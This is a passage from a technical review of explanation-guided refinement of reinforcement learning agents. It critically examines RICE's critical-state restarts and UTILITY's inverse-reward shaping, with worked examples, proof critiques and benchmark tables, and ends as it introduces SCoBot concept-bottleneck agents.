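η is the expected return, ξ(s) is the probability that the mask leaves the action alone in state s, and A(s, random) is the average advantage of a random action there. E averages over the states that the masked agent visits. The target agent's own actions don't appear in the equation because their average advantage is zero by definition. If a random action is never better on average than the agent's usual behaviour, in any state, the right-hand side can't be positive. Cheng and colleagues consider this condition reasonable because a trained policy should be much better than a random one.

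### One round of refinement

Once the mask is ready, RICE repeats the following round many times:

1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a threshold p, the program lets the original agent play an episode, rates each state with the mask and resets the simulator to the most critical one. Otherwise the simulator begins from a normal starting state.
2. The agent acts until the episode ends. At every step it collects the task's reward plus a bonus for novelty.
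3. PPO updates the agent's policy, and the program updates the network that calculates the novelty bonus.

In one recorded run, the agent steered a simulated car across two lanes into the path of another car and crashed. The mask gave the lane change the highest importance score. RICE can restart the simulation at that moment, so the agent can try something else without first driving the whole route. After refinement, the agent found another path and reached its destination.

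The starting states of the practice episodes follow a mixed distribution:

μ(s) = β · d(s) + (1 − β) · ρ(s)

Here d is the distribution of critical states, ρ is the distribution of normal starting states, and β is the share of episodes that begin in a critical state. The threshold p in the program corresponds to β. With β = 0.25, about 250 of every 1,000 episodes begin in a critical state. If one state makes up 10 per cent of d, about 25 of those 250 begin there.

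The novelty bonus comes from random network distillation, an existing exploration method. It uses two networks. One, f, has random weights that never change, so its output for each state is arbitrary but fixed. The other, f̂, learns to predict that output from the states the agent has visited. The agent's reward becomes

R + λ · ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

where s′ is the state the agent has just reached and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose f gives the numbers 0.3 and −0.8 for a new state, and f̂ predicts 0.1 and −0.2. The squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, so with λ = 0.01 the agent earns an extra 0.004. (RICE also rescales the error, which this example leaves out.) After many visits to similar states, the prediction is nearly right and the bonus almost disappears. By then the agent is again learning mainly from the task's own reward.

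### Why the agent still needs its normal starting point

Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of RICE by adding them one at a time in a security task, where an agent alters malware to test a detector. The score is the percentage of files the detector misses over 500 test runs from the normal starting states.

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| PPO from normal starting states | 38.8 |
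| PPO from critical states only | 36.2 |
| PPO from a mixture of both | 58.4 |
| PPO from a mixture of both, with the novelty bonus | 68.2 |

Cheng and colleagues found that the agent that had practised only from critical states scored 50.8 when tested from those states, but 36.2 from the normal start. They take the drop as evidence that the agent overfitted, learning to finish episodes from the critical states but not to play well from the beginning. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because critical states may be easier to succeed from, and they do not report how the original agent scored there. The two agents that became worse after this kind of training are better evidence.

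The mixture produced the largest improvement in the table, but the table has no row for a mixture with random states, so it can't show whether the agent needed critical states or just more varied ones.

Cheng and colleagues also varied p in all eight tasks. The agents did poorly with p = 0 and p = 1, and generally did best with 0.25 or 0.5. With p = 0, the agent gets the novelty bonus but always starts from the beginning, so the bonus alone doesn't account for the improvement. Removing the bonus also made the results noticeably worse, although its exact size hardly mattered.

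### What the theory guarantees

Cheng and colleagues support the method with an upper limit on the gap between the refined agent and the best possible one. Both returns count from the normal starting states:

gap ≤ ε / (β(1 − γ)²) · max d\*(s)/d(s)

The number ε is a limit on how much the refined agent could still gain, on average, by improving a single action in the states it meets during practice. It is small if training has converged. The distribution d\* gives the share of time that the best policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. The fraction compares this with the share of practice the agent spends in the same state, and only the largest ratio over all states is used. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state that makes up 1 per cent of d, the ratio for that state is 10.

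Training corrects mistakes in the states where the agent practises. If the best policy spends much of its time in other states, the agent may still have serious faults there. The upper bound on the gap is therefore smaller when the agent's practice better covers the states the best policy visits.

The bound is useful only if the original agent visits every state that the best policy visits. RICE needs this coverage assumption because it takes its critical states from the original agent's episodes. The corridor agent with the side door violates this assumption. Its episodes never contain cell 3, so the mask can't select it.

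Cheng and colleagues argue that critical states are better restart points than random ones because choosing states with the mask is equivalent to sampling them from a better policy than the original. Their proof gives each state-action pair a weight that rises with its Q-value. Suppose an agent in some state is equally likely to step left or right, and the Q-values are 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. If the weights are proportional to these values, the reweighted policy steps right 80 per cent of the time, which is an improvement.

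But the mask receives only the state. If both actions in a state get the same weight, the policy still steps left and right equally often and has not improved. Cheng and colleagues reply that the mask implicitly takes the action into account, but the proof depends on this claim. The program also uses only the most critical state of each episode. If the best policy needs a state that never ranks highest, that state would have no weight in d, and the ratio would be infinite.

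The argument also assumes that a better policy always covers the best policy's states at least as well as a worse one. Cheng and colleagues check this in an example with only two states. Suppose the best policy spends 90 per cent of its time in state A, which has the higher reward. A policy that spends 30 per cent of its time there has a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and one that spends 60 per cent has a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. With two states, more time in A always means both a higher return and a lower ratio.

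With three states, this can fail. Imagine that an agent can reach a goal by a shortcut or a detour and earns rewards only at the goal. These figures for the share of time in each place are invented:

| Policy | Goal | Shortcut | Detour | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Dawdles on the shortcut | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Usually takes the detour | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 10 |

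The policy that usually takes the detour gets more reward than the one that dawdles, because it spends more time at the goal. But it rarely visits the shortcut, so it covers the best policy's states much worse than the dawdling policy does.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a tighter limit doesn't prove that an agent is better, so the case for critical states depends on the experiments. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, a ratio of 10 gives a limit of 20, and a ratio of 5 gives a limit of 10. The theorem would still hold if the agent with the limit of 20 were 4 points below the best policy and the agent with the limit of 10 were 8 points below it. If ε were 0.001, the limits would be 200 and 100. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can have a return above 100, so every policy would satisfy both limits.

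### Critical states against random ones

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applied tasks. Three of the robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, have to move forward, and the fourth, Reacher, is an arm that has to touch a target. The applied tasks are driving, network defence, altering malware and selfish mining, a known weakness of blockchain systems. For the random-explanation control, they kept the mixed starting states, the novelty bonus and PPO, but replaced each critical state with a random state from the agent's episodes.

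The table shows average scores, with standard deviations for the two versions of RICE. The last column shows how much of RICE's gain the agents also achieved when training restarted from random states.

| Task | Before | More PPO | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states | Share of gain with random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 ± 39 | 3,664 ± 21 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 ± 6 | 3,983 ± 3 | 94% |
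| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 ± 0.42 | −2.66 ± 0.03 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 ± 1 | 2,139 ± 3 | 94% |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 ± 0.28 | 16.56 ± 0.63 | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 ± 2.34 | −20.02 ± 0.32 | None (worse) |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 ± 1.77 | 17.03 ± 1.65 | 21% |
| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 48.60 ± 7.60 | 57.53 ± 8.71 | 42% |

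For the robots, the explanation helped very little. In Hopper, restarting from critical states raised the score by 104 points and restarting from random ones raised it by 90, a difference smaller than either standard deviation. In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the difference is larger than the standard deviations, so it is more likely to be real, but it is only about 0.3 per cent of the score. In Reacher, critical states gave a somewhat better average and much steadier results.

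These robots also achieved between 76 and 95 per cent of RICE's gain with more PPO training alone, at a lower learning rate. Cheng and colleagues call such improvements marginal, but the robots seem to have still had room to improve through ordinary training.

In three of the applied tasks, however, critical states helped much more than random ones. Random states gave the driving agent about a fifth of the gain that critical states did, and the mining agent a third. They made the network defender worse, while critical states improved its score by 3.62. In all three tasks, the difference is at least twice either standard deviation. The malware result is less certain, because the difference of about 9 points is hardly larger than the standard deviations.

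Plain PPO beat the random version of RICE in five of the eight tasks, so restarting from varied states and rewarding novelty did not reliably help. The results for network defence and mining are more convincing because RICE with critical states also clearly beat plain PPO there. In driving, it beat plain PPO by 3.66 points, but the plain PPO result had a standard deviation of 3.10.

A likely reason for the contrast is that some tasks have more decisive moments than others. A walking robot repeats much the same movement, and almost every step affects its balance, so a random state is probably about as useful as any other. A driver may have only a few moments that decide whether it crashes, and a random choice will usually miss them. Consistent with this explanation, Cheng and colleagues found that random states gave worse results than critical ones in sparse-reward versions of Hopper, Walker2d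 and HalfCheetah, where the robot earns a reward only after travelling a certain distance.

They also tried two other explainers, AIRS and Integrated Gradients, on the four ordinary robot tasks. Integrated Gradients divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. In all four tasks, random states gave the lowest score, followed by Integrated Gradients, AIRS and then the mask, which gave the highest. In Hopper, the scores in that order were 3,649, 3,653, 3,654 and 3,664. The consistent order suggests that better explanations help, even where the effect is small.

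The comparison with random states could still favour the mask, because Cheng and colleagues used different values of p and λ for different tasks and do not report tuning them separately for random states. In network defence, half of the practice episodes began away from the normal start, and random states might have done less harm with a smaller share. Training the mask for that task also took 10 million simulator steps, and they do not report how well plain PPO does with that many extra steps.

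### Can this mask explain a weak agent?

RICE is meant for agents that perform below their potential, but *StateMask* had already shown that a mask trained to maximise return explains weak agents less faithfully. Cheng and colleagues found that in Breakthrough, the masked agent's return differed from the target agent's by 28.57 per cent with this mask, compared with 12.89 per cent with the original. They explain that the masked agent had become better than the agent it was supposed to explain.

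According to the theorem in *RICE*, this can't happen if random actions are never better on average than the target agent's behaviour, so that condition must have failed for at least some of those agents. It also fails for the corridor agent that always steps left towards the side door. In cell 3, a step right has an advantage of +0.595 and a step left has 0, so a random action has an average advantage of about +0.30. If the simulator sometimes started this agent in cell 3, a mask that maximises return would randomise its action there and label the cell unimportant, even though that is where the agent should practise.

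Despite this problem, refinement worked as well with the simpler mask as with the original. Cheng and colleagues ran RICE with both masks, and the scores were very close in all eight tasks. The driver scored 17.03 with the simpler mask and 16.28 with the original, and the network defender scored −20.02 and −20.07. The agents in these tasks may not have been weak enough to reveal a difference. Hopper improved by only 3 per cent, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah by less than 6, so all three were probably already fairly good. The network defender had won a public competition. A better test would compare the two masks on half-trained agents and then refine those agents.

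### Choosing restart states without an explanation

A developer can also choose where practice begins without identifying critical states. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an existing policy to guide the first part of an episode, then a second policy takes over and learns from there. At first the guide acts nearly to the end, so the new policy only has to learn the last few steps. Once the two together perform well enough, the handover moves to an earlier step, so the new policy gradually learns the task backwards. A variant chooses the handover step at random.

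This approach doesn't need a simulator that can return to an arbitrary state, because the guide brings the agent there. It also doesn't need a mask. But its schedule depends on the number of steps, not on what happens in them. If a driver's fatal mistake comes at step 40 of 100, training may spend a long time on the last 60 steps before the new policy takes over early enough to avoid the mistake.

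In the experiments with RICE, the jump-start method did worse than plain PPO in seven of the eight tasks. In driving, it raised the score only from 10.30 to 11.26. But Cheng and colleagues had to adapt the method for refinement by making the new policy a copy of the guide, so at first, handing control from one to the other doesn't change the agent's behavior. A poor result in this setting is weak evidence of how well the method trains a new agent with help from an old one.

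PPO++, a 2023 method by Chang and colleagues, mixes normal starting states with states that an existing policy has visited. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a special case of their method with a random explanation. Their random-state control is therefore also close to a test of PPO++, except that it adds the novelty bonus. For the robots, a developer would lose little by using random visited states instead of training a mask.

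Go-Explore, an earlier method for tasks in which rewards are hard to find, also returns to states the agent has reached and explores from there. Cheng and colleagues describe its exploration as typically random, whereas RICE rewards the agent for finding new states. A later version of Go-Explore trains the agent to return to a chosen state through a series of intermediate goals. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RICE could do the same when a direct reset is impossible, with the critical state as the final goal.

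Another possible signal is the temporal-difference error, which measures how far a step's result differs from the critic's estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the corridor without the side door, an agent that steps from cell 3 into cell 4 earns 1 and the episode ends. A critic that still values cell 3 at 0.736 has an error of 0.264, so it can still learn from this step. Once it values the cell at 1, the error is zero. Cell 3 is still the most critical state, but a good agent gains nothing from more practice there. Cheng and colleagues propose using such errors, or signs that the policy has stopped changing, to remove critical states that the agent has already mastered, but they leave this to future work.

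An error of zero doesn't mean the agent has found the best action, though. The agent at the side door earns 0.5 for leaving, and its critic correctly expects 0.5, so the error is zero even though a better route exists. Temporal-difference errors could help filter a list of critical states, but they would not find this kind of trap.

### An outside test

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) re-ran RICE with its published code as a baseline for their own method. They used Hopper and Walker2d again and added Pong and Ant, a four-legged robot. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over several random seeds.

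| Task | PPO agent | After RICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Hopper | 3,572 ± 86 | 3,756 ± 69 |
| Walker2d | 3,640 ± 99 | 3,722 ± 56 |
| Ant | 5,865 ± 127 | 5,932 ± 92 |

RICE improved the three robots, but only Hopper's gain was larger than the standard deviations. It made no difference in Pong. Tan and colleagues think RICE has difficulty finding critical states in Pong because the agent gets a reward only when a point is won or lost. That would be surprising, since the original mask had high fidelity in Pong and RICE did best on tasks with sparse rewards. Another baseline, which learns an additional reward and uses no explanation, did slightly better than RICE in all four tasks.

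This rerun supports the finding that RICE modestly improves robots. It doesn't test the more interesting result from the applied tasks, because Tan and colleagues used only games and robots, and their main comparison didn't include restarting from random states.

### Where restarting does not help

Like the original mask, RICE needs a simulator, and the simulator must be able to return to a saved state. In the real world, the same actions may not lead back to the same state, because traffic and other conditions change. Most developers of driving agents have a simulator for early training, so they can often meet this requirement.

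For RICE to help, the original agent must also have visited useful states. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Cheng and colleagues trained an agent for a million steps, but it still often got stuck near its starting point. The mask had no useful moments to choose from, and RICE worked no better than the novelty bonus alone. A developer with such an agent would need to improve its exploration before using RICE.

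RICE also has no step for retraining the mask as the agent changes, so its explanation can go out of date. RICE may keep returning the driver to the dangerous lane change long after the driver has learned to avoid it.

Finally, an agent may be stuck because its reward is faulty. In the malware task, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the agent repeated one action several times for a similar reward each time, although the mask rated only the first use as important. They found and corrected two faults in the reward function. A new agent trained for as long as the original then scored 72.0, compared with 42.2 for the original and 57.5 for RICE with the faulty reward. As with the network simulator that AIRS helped to correct, the explanation was more useful when people used it to find out why training had gone wrong than when a program used it to choose where to practise.

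## UTILITY: explaining why an agent falls short, then correcting its reward

Liu and Zhu point out that EDGE, StateMask and RICE identify the critical states that decide an agent's return, but don't explain why the return is lower than it could be. Their method, UTILITY, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, looks for an agent's mistakes in its recorded episodes. It describes these mistakes both as a reward function under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal and as a list of single actions that were worse than an available alternative. It then trains a better policy with an adjusted reward and a limit on those actions.

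In one example, a drone starts in the lower-left corner of a map and should fly to a goal in the upper-right corner. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. After training, the drone flies off course and never reaches the goal.

### The reward that would make the drone right

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes this as swapping the learner's inputs and outputs. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact definition:

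minimise L(π_r, D) over r, where π_r maximises J_r(π)

Here D is the set of recordings, J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π under the reward r, and L measures the mismatch between a policy and the recordings. The program proposes a reward, finds the best policy for it, compares that policy with the recordings and adjusts the reward.

Liu and Zhu use a version that looks for the reward under which the recorded actions are most probable. Suppose the drone reached the same fork ten times and flew right in all but one of them. If the best policy for one candidate reward flies right with probability 0.9, the probability of those ten choices is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If the best policy for another candidate flies right with probability 0.5, it is about 0.001. The first reward explains the recordings about 40 times better. (The best policy can be random here because the method also rewards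 randomness, as SAC does.)

The search produces a reward r̂ and a policy that imitates the agent. Liu and Zhu's high-level explanation is the comparison of r̂ with the true reward r. For the drone, they show the two rewards as heat maps, which look very different. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Place | r | r̂ | r − r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Where the drone ends up | 0 | 1 | −1 |
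| Open space on the way | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

According to this table, the drone behaves as if the wrong place were worth the most. A person can easily see that on a map with two coordinates. But Liu and Zhu concede that people can't easily read r̂, which is itself a neural network, when the robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds. *State2Explanation* (2023) objects similarly to learned rewards in general, because a black-box reward doesn't show why an action earns a high reward.

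A deeper problem is that many rewards lead to the same behaviour. *IR³* (2026), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, acknowledges this. In the corridor without the side door, always stepping right is optimal both for the true reward of 1 in cell 4 and for a penalty of 1 on every step until the episode ends. If the program infers the penalty, r − r̂ is 1 for the first two steps and 2 for the last. The agent has made no mistake, so a gap between r and r̂ does not prove an error.

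### Misleading actions

The low-level explanation is a list of state-action pairs, each consisting of a state and the action that the agent took there. Ideally, it would contain the actions that the best possible policy would avoid, but nobody knows that policy. Liu and Zhu instead use the agent's own Q-values under the true reward and define a misleading level:

l(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

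The maximum is over all actions a′ available in state s. If l is above zero, taking another action and then returning to the usual policy would have led to a higher expected return. Liu and Zhu call such a pair misleading.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the drone flies right at point A, from where it never reaches the goal. Q(right) is then 0. If it flew up instead and then followed its usual policy, it would reach the goal on the fourth step, so Q(up) is 0.9³ = 0.729. The misleading level of flying right is 0.729. At point B, which is further away, flying up would bring the drone to the goal on the eighth step, so the level is 0.9⁷ = 0.478. At point C, no single change of direction would get the drone to the goal, so every Q-value is 0. The misleading level is therefore also 0, even though the drone fails to reach the goal from there too. In the paper's figure, Liu and Zhu mark the five pairs with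 the highest levels.

This measure avoids a weakness of critical states, which is that the agent may already play well in them. In the corridor without the side door, HIGHLIGHTS would rate cell 3 as the most important for an agent that always steps right. But stepping right there has a misleading level of 0, because it is the best action.

Liu and Zhu prove that a policy is optimal if no action it might choose, in any state, has a misleading level above zero. But the recordings contain only the states the agent visited. In the corridor with the side door, an agent that always leaves by the door would do worse if it stepped right once from cell 1, so its only recorded action has a misleading level of 0 and the list is empty. Its one non-optimal choice by this measure is in cell 3, which it never reaches.

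The list can even contain a correct action. Suppose the agent steps right from cell 1 one time in ten, then always turns back. Its Q-value for stepping right in cell 1 is about 0.397, compared with 0.5 for leaving by the door. Stepping right therefore has a misleading level of 0.103, even though it is the first step on the best route, because its Q-value also depends on what the agent does next.

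### Adjusting the reward

Reward shaping means changing the reward during training so that an agent learns faster or better. In the corridor, a designer could add a small bonus for each step right to guide the agent before it first reaches cell 4. If the bonus is badly chosen, the agent may learn to collect it and neglect the task.

UTILITY builds its shaped reward from the high-level explanation:

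r_θ = r + θ · (r − r̂)

UTILITY learns the function θ, which sets the strength and direction of the correction for each state and action. With θ = 0.5 everywhere, the drone's reward rises from 1 to 1.4 at the goal and falls from 0 to −0.5 at the place where it used to end up. With θ = 0, the agent gets the true reward r, and with θ = −1, it gets r̂. Liu and Zhu compare the agent to a biased machine that receives r but behaves as if it had received r̂. They want to find an input that makes it behave correctly for r.

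This correction could stop the agent from settling for the side door, which the list of misleading actions can't do. Suppose r̂ is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. The true reward is 0.5 at the door and 1 in cell 4, so with θ = 1 the shaped reward is 0 at the door and 2 in cell 4. The agent then gains nothing by going to the door. But UTILITY can discover that this θ is useful only if some of its practice episodes reach cell 4.

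*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) had already introduced a way to learn how strongly to apply a designer's shaping reward. On CartPole and MuJoCo tasks, its algorithms made full use of helpful shaping rewards and ignored harmful ones or turned them into helpful ones. UTILITY takes its shaping signal from an explanation of the agent rather than from a designer. *State2Explanation* also turns explanations into rewards, but its explanations use concepts that people understand, and a look-up assigns a value to each concept. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses SHAP scores to spread a single reward over the parts of a language model's answer.

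### Three nested loops

For the misleading pairs, UTILITY adds a cost c, which is positive for a pair on the list and zero for all others. The expected total cost, J_c, must stay within a budget b. With b = 0, the new policy has to avoid the listed pairs completely. The full problem is to

maximise J_r(π_θ) over θ,

where π_θ maximises J_{r_θ}(π) + H(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

H is the bonus for randomness. The policy trains on the shaped reward, but UTILITY evaluates θ by the true return J_r. A shaped reward that is easy to collect but useless for the task therefore scores badly.

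Three loops, one inside another, solve this problem:

- The inner loop trains the policy while θ and the price of a misleading pair, λ, stay fixed. The policy's reward for each step is r_θ − λc, plus the bonus for randomness.
- The middle loop adjusts λ. If the policy exceeds the budget, the price rises, and if it stays below the budget, the price falls. Suppose the budget is 1, the current cost is 3 and the step size is 0.5. The price then rises by 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.
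- The outer loop changes θ in the direction that should most increase the true return of the resulting policy. The calculation takes into account that a new θ will also change λ.

In the theoretical version, the inner loop makes one policy update for the first value of λ, two for the second and so on. Ten values of λ for each θ therefore require 55 updates, and the drone's 200 training iterations would have required at least 11,000. In practice, Liu and Zhu reduce the work by starting each loop from its previous result, because a small change in λ usually requires only a small change in the policy.

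### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and Zhu prove that the outer loop converges to a stationary point, where no small change in θ has a first-order effect on the true return. The theorem assumes that the shaped reward is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. The stationary point may be only a local optimum, so the theorem doesn't rule out a trap like the side door. Convergence can also be slow. Even with the best step sizes, halving one part of the error bound takes about four times as many outer steps.

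They also state a stronger theorem, that with finitely many states and actions, the return approaches the best return any policy can achieve as the numbers of outer and middle steps go to infinity. This theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which use simulated robots with continuous positions and movements and a limited number of steps.

Even in a finite environment, the stronger theorem can hold only if some optimal policy stays within the budget, a condition that Liu and Zhu do not state. The earlier corridor agent sometimes steps right from cell 1 and then turns back, and UTILITY lists that step as misleading. With a budget of 0, the new policy cannot take that step, so its return from cell 1 is at most 0.5, while the best policy gets 0.81.

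The proof also has a gap. It shows that every Q-value depends on θ, and concludes that if the true return no longer responds to θ, it no longer responds to any single Q-value either. This doesn't follow, because the effects of different Q-values can cancel out. If a change in θ raises two Q-values equally, and one increase raises the return by 2 while the other lowers it by 2, the return stays the same even though it depends on both Q-values. The proof also lets the shaped reward grow without limit, but relies on a convergence theorem that assumes the reward is bounded.

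### Results with delayed rewards

Liu and Zhu tested UTILITY on four MuJoCo robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. In the main experiments, the simulator added up the reward over every 20 steps and gave the agent the total at the end, so a 100-step episode contained only five rewards. Liu and Zhu trained SAC agents until performance stopped improving and recorded the agents' behaviour. They then compared UTILITY with RICE and two methods that use no explanation. One is self-imitation learning, in which the agent repeats its past successes. The other learns an additional reward from scratch.

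The table shows average returns over five random seeds, including results for separate parts of UTILITY. "Constraint" means the limit on misleading pairs.

| Delayed task | SAC | Constraint only | RICE | Shaping without r − r̂ | Shaping only | UTILITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 422 | 456 | 611 | 696 | 716 |
| Hopper | 193 | 210 | 233 | 255 | 289 | 318 |
| Walker2d | 135 | 176 | 177 | 191 | 211 | 243 |
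| Ant | 68 | 75 | 77 | 77 | 88 | 106 |

UTILITY had the highest return in all four tasks. The better of self-imitation learning and the learned additional reward scored 548, 263, 205 and 81, and UTILITY's lead was larger than the standard deviations each time. It also led in all four tasks when rewards were not delayed, but the gains were smaller. In HalfCheetah, for example, it raised the return by 20 per cent without the delay, compared with 87 per cent with it.

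Most of the improvement came from reward shaping. The constraint alone beat RICE in only two of eight comparisons, although Liu and Zhu write that it beats RICE and treat this as evidence that their misleading pairs are correct. With delayed rewards, RICE had the higher average in all four tasks, clearly in HalfCheetah and Hopper and by less than 2 points in Walker2d and Ant. With ordinary rewards, the constraint did better in Hopper (268 against 243) and Walker2d (197 against 189), RICE did better in Ant (322 against 317), and the two tied at 701 in HalfCheetah.

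The column "Shaping without r − r̂" gives the most informative comparison in the paper, because this version learns a shaped reward without either explanation. It achieved 68 per cent of UTILITY's gain over SAC in HalfCheetah, about half in Hopper and Walker2d, and 24 per cent in Ant. Adding r − r̂ raised the return in every task, so the high-level explanation seems to help.

It is less clear that the explanation helps by revealing the agent's mistakes. In the delayed tasks, the true reward is zero on 95 of every 100 steps, so on those steps r − r̂ is −r̂ and the shaped reward is −θr̂. The explanation may therefore help mainly by giving the agent some reward on every step, with θ determining whether that reward counts for or against an action. Liu and Zhu give this frequent feedback as one reason for UTILITY's success. With ordinary rewards, where frequent feedback matters less, r − r̂ still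 raised the return by 29 to 53 points over shaping without it. A better control, which Liu and Zhu did not try, would replace r̂ with a random reward or one learned from a different agent.

They also did not test a constraint on randomly chosen pairs. The closest test they ran constrained the critical states that RICE selects, and this lowered the return below SAC's in seven of the eight tasks. That result supports their point that a critical state is not necessarily a mistake. But random pairs would be a fairer comparison, because training an agent to avoid the moments when it plays well will almost certainly make it worse.

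### Does a higher return show that an explanation is correct?

Liu and Zhu measure an explanation's fidelity by checking whether the return rises after a repair based on it. The return rose with both of their explanations, so they conclude that both are correct. This test is circular if used to find out whether correct explanations improve agents, because it counts any explanation that leads to an improvement as correct.

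The UTILITY experiments show why the test is too weak. Shaping without r − r̂ raised the return in all eight tasks, although it used no explanation that anyone could check for correctness. And since UTILITY learns θ, it may be able to ignore or reverse a misleading r̂, as the earlier algorithms did with harmful shaping rewards, and so succeed with an incorrect explanation.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to language models. The researchers trace a model's poor answers to particular training examples, reduce the influence of those examples and treat better answers as evidence that the explanation has high fidelity. In one experiment, on prompts that had originally drawn poor answers, the repaired model's answers beat the original's 76.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed a restriction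 that protected the model's good answers, that figure rose to 88.2 per cent, but the win rate over all the validation prompts fell from 73.4 to 43.7 per cent. Both versions used the same explanation, so its accuracy can't explain these differences.

One reply is to give up the idea that repair measures accuracy and to treat it as a separate goal. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, argue that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. They propose a benchmark in which researchers deliberately damage an agent and a language model tries to repair it with the help of an explanation. The score is

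(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is the agent's performance. If the broken agent scores 2, the healthy one 10 and the repaired one 8, the repair score is 0.75. If the language model reaches only 6 without an explanation, its score is 0.5, and the explanation gets credit for the difference of 0.25. This comparison removes much of the circularity, because an explanation gets no credit for a repair that would have worked without it. Rachum and colleagues have designed the benchmark but not yet run it.

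They concede that a method could raise the score by "short-circuiting understanding rather than building it". One of their planned faults shows how this could happen. An agent collects treasures on a grid, where a large treasure is worth 10 and a small one is worth 1. Its discount factor is wrongly set to 0.3 instead of 0.99. Suppose it can reach a small treasure on the next step or a large one on the fourth. With the correct discount, the large treasure is worth about 9.7. With the wrong discount, it is worth only 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27, so the agent takes the small treasure.

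If the inverse method uses the correct discount, the inferred reward will make the agent appear to undervalue large treasures. A developer who believes this could raise the large reward to 40. The agent would then value it at 1.08 and go for it. This would raise the true return even though the diagnosis was wrong, since the fault was in the discount. Any fault looks like a mistaken preference in an inferred reward, whether the real cause is a short planning horizon, too little exploration or a poor training setting.

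Other researchers look for causes in the training process. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traces poor learning to individual training records with misleading advantage estimates. In a small grid world, some of these records showed the agent moving away from its goal but still receiving a positive advantage. Liu and Zhu's *Leveraging Explanation to Improve Generalization of Meta Reinforcement Learning* looks for critical training tasks. Both approaches come closer to explaining why an agent learned the wrong thing, whereas r̂ describes what it learned.

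### Is this just policy improvement?

A misleading pair contains an action with a lower Q-value than the best alternative. Reinforcement learning algorithms have always looked for such actions. According to the policy improvement theorem, a policy gets better, or at least no worse, if it switches to the action with the highest Q-value in every state. SAC's actor already learns to favour actions with high Q-values. Liu and Zhu acknowledge the connection, writing that their constraint works by "facilitating a policy improvement step" and helps the agent by leaving it fewer bad actions to choose from.

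The constraint uses less information than an ordinary improvement step. At point A, the drone's Q-values show that flying up is best, but the constraint only discourages flying right, so the drone still has to find the better direction. The constraint is also hard to apply to continuous movements. An agent almost never repeats exactly the same state and action, so a useful constraint must also cover similar pairs. Liu and Zhu define the cost only for the listed pairs and do not explain how far it extends.

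UTILITY may still find mistakes that SAC's critic missed. During training, the critic has to estimate the values of a policy that keeps changing, and its errors may be why learning stopped. After training, UTILITY can measure the Q-values of a single fixed policy more accurately, over many episodes. A short list of mistakes is also useful to a developer, however it was derived. But if the benefit comes from better Q-values, ordinary policy improvement with the same values should do as well or better, and Liu and Zhu did not make this comparison. Among the delayed tasks, the constraint alone beat SAC by more than the standard deviations only in Walker2d.

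The reply also shows how much UTILITY depends on a simulator. It can learn r̂'s imitator from recordings without access to the agent's weights or value estimates. But to measure the Q-values, it starts many episodes from chosen states and actions, so the simulator must let it reset to them, as with RICE. These Q-values belong to the imitator, not the original agent, so a poor imitation could lead UTILITY to identify the wrong actions as mistakes. The three loops then need more practice in the environment. Liu and Zhu name this need for interaction as a limitation and hope to extend UTILITY to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from stored data. They also suggest explaining the improved policy and repeating the process, but they tested only one round.

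## People who correct an agent after seeing an explanation

UTILITY corrects an agent without anyone reading the explanation. A person who reads the explanation can add knowledge of what the agent was supposed to learn, which the reward may not capture. For example, an agent can earn a nearly perfect score using a strategy that fails when the game changes slightly, and its score in the original game won't show this.

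In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) read their Pong agent's decision rules and found that it followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They fixed the agent by removing the opponent from its input.

### An agent built from readable steps

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that contains only quantities people understand, such as the position of a ball. Everything the model does afterwards has to depend on those quantities. Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents, because they have two such stages:

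screen → objects → relations → action

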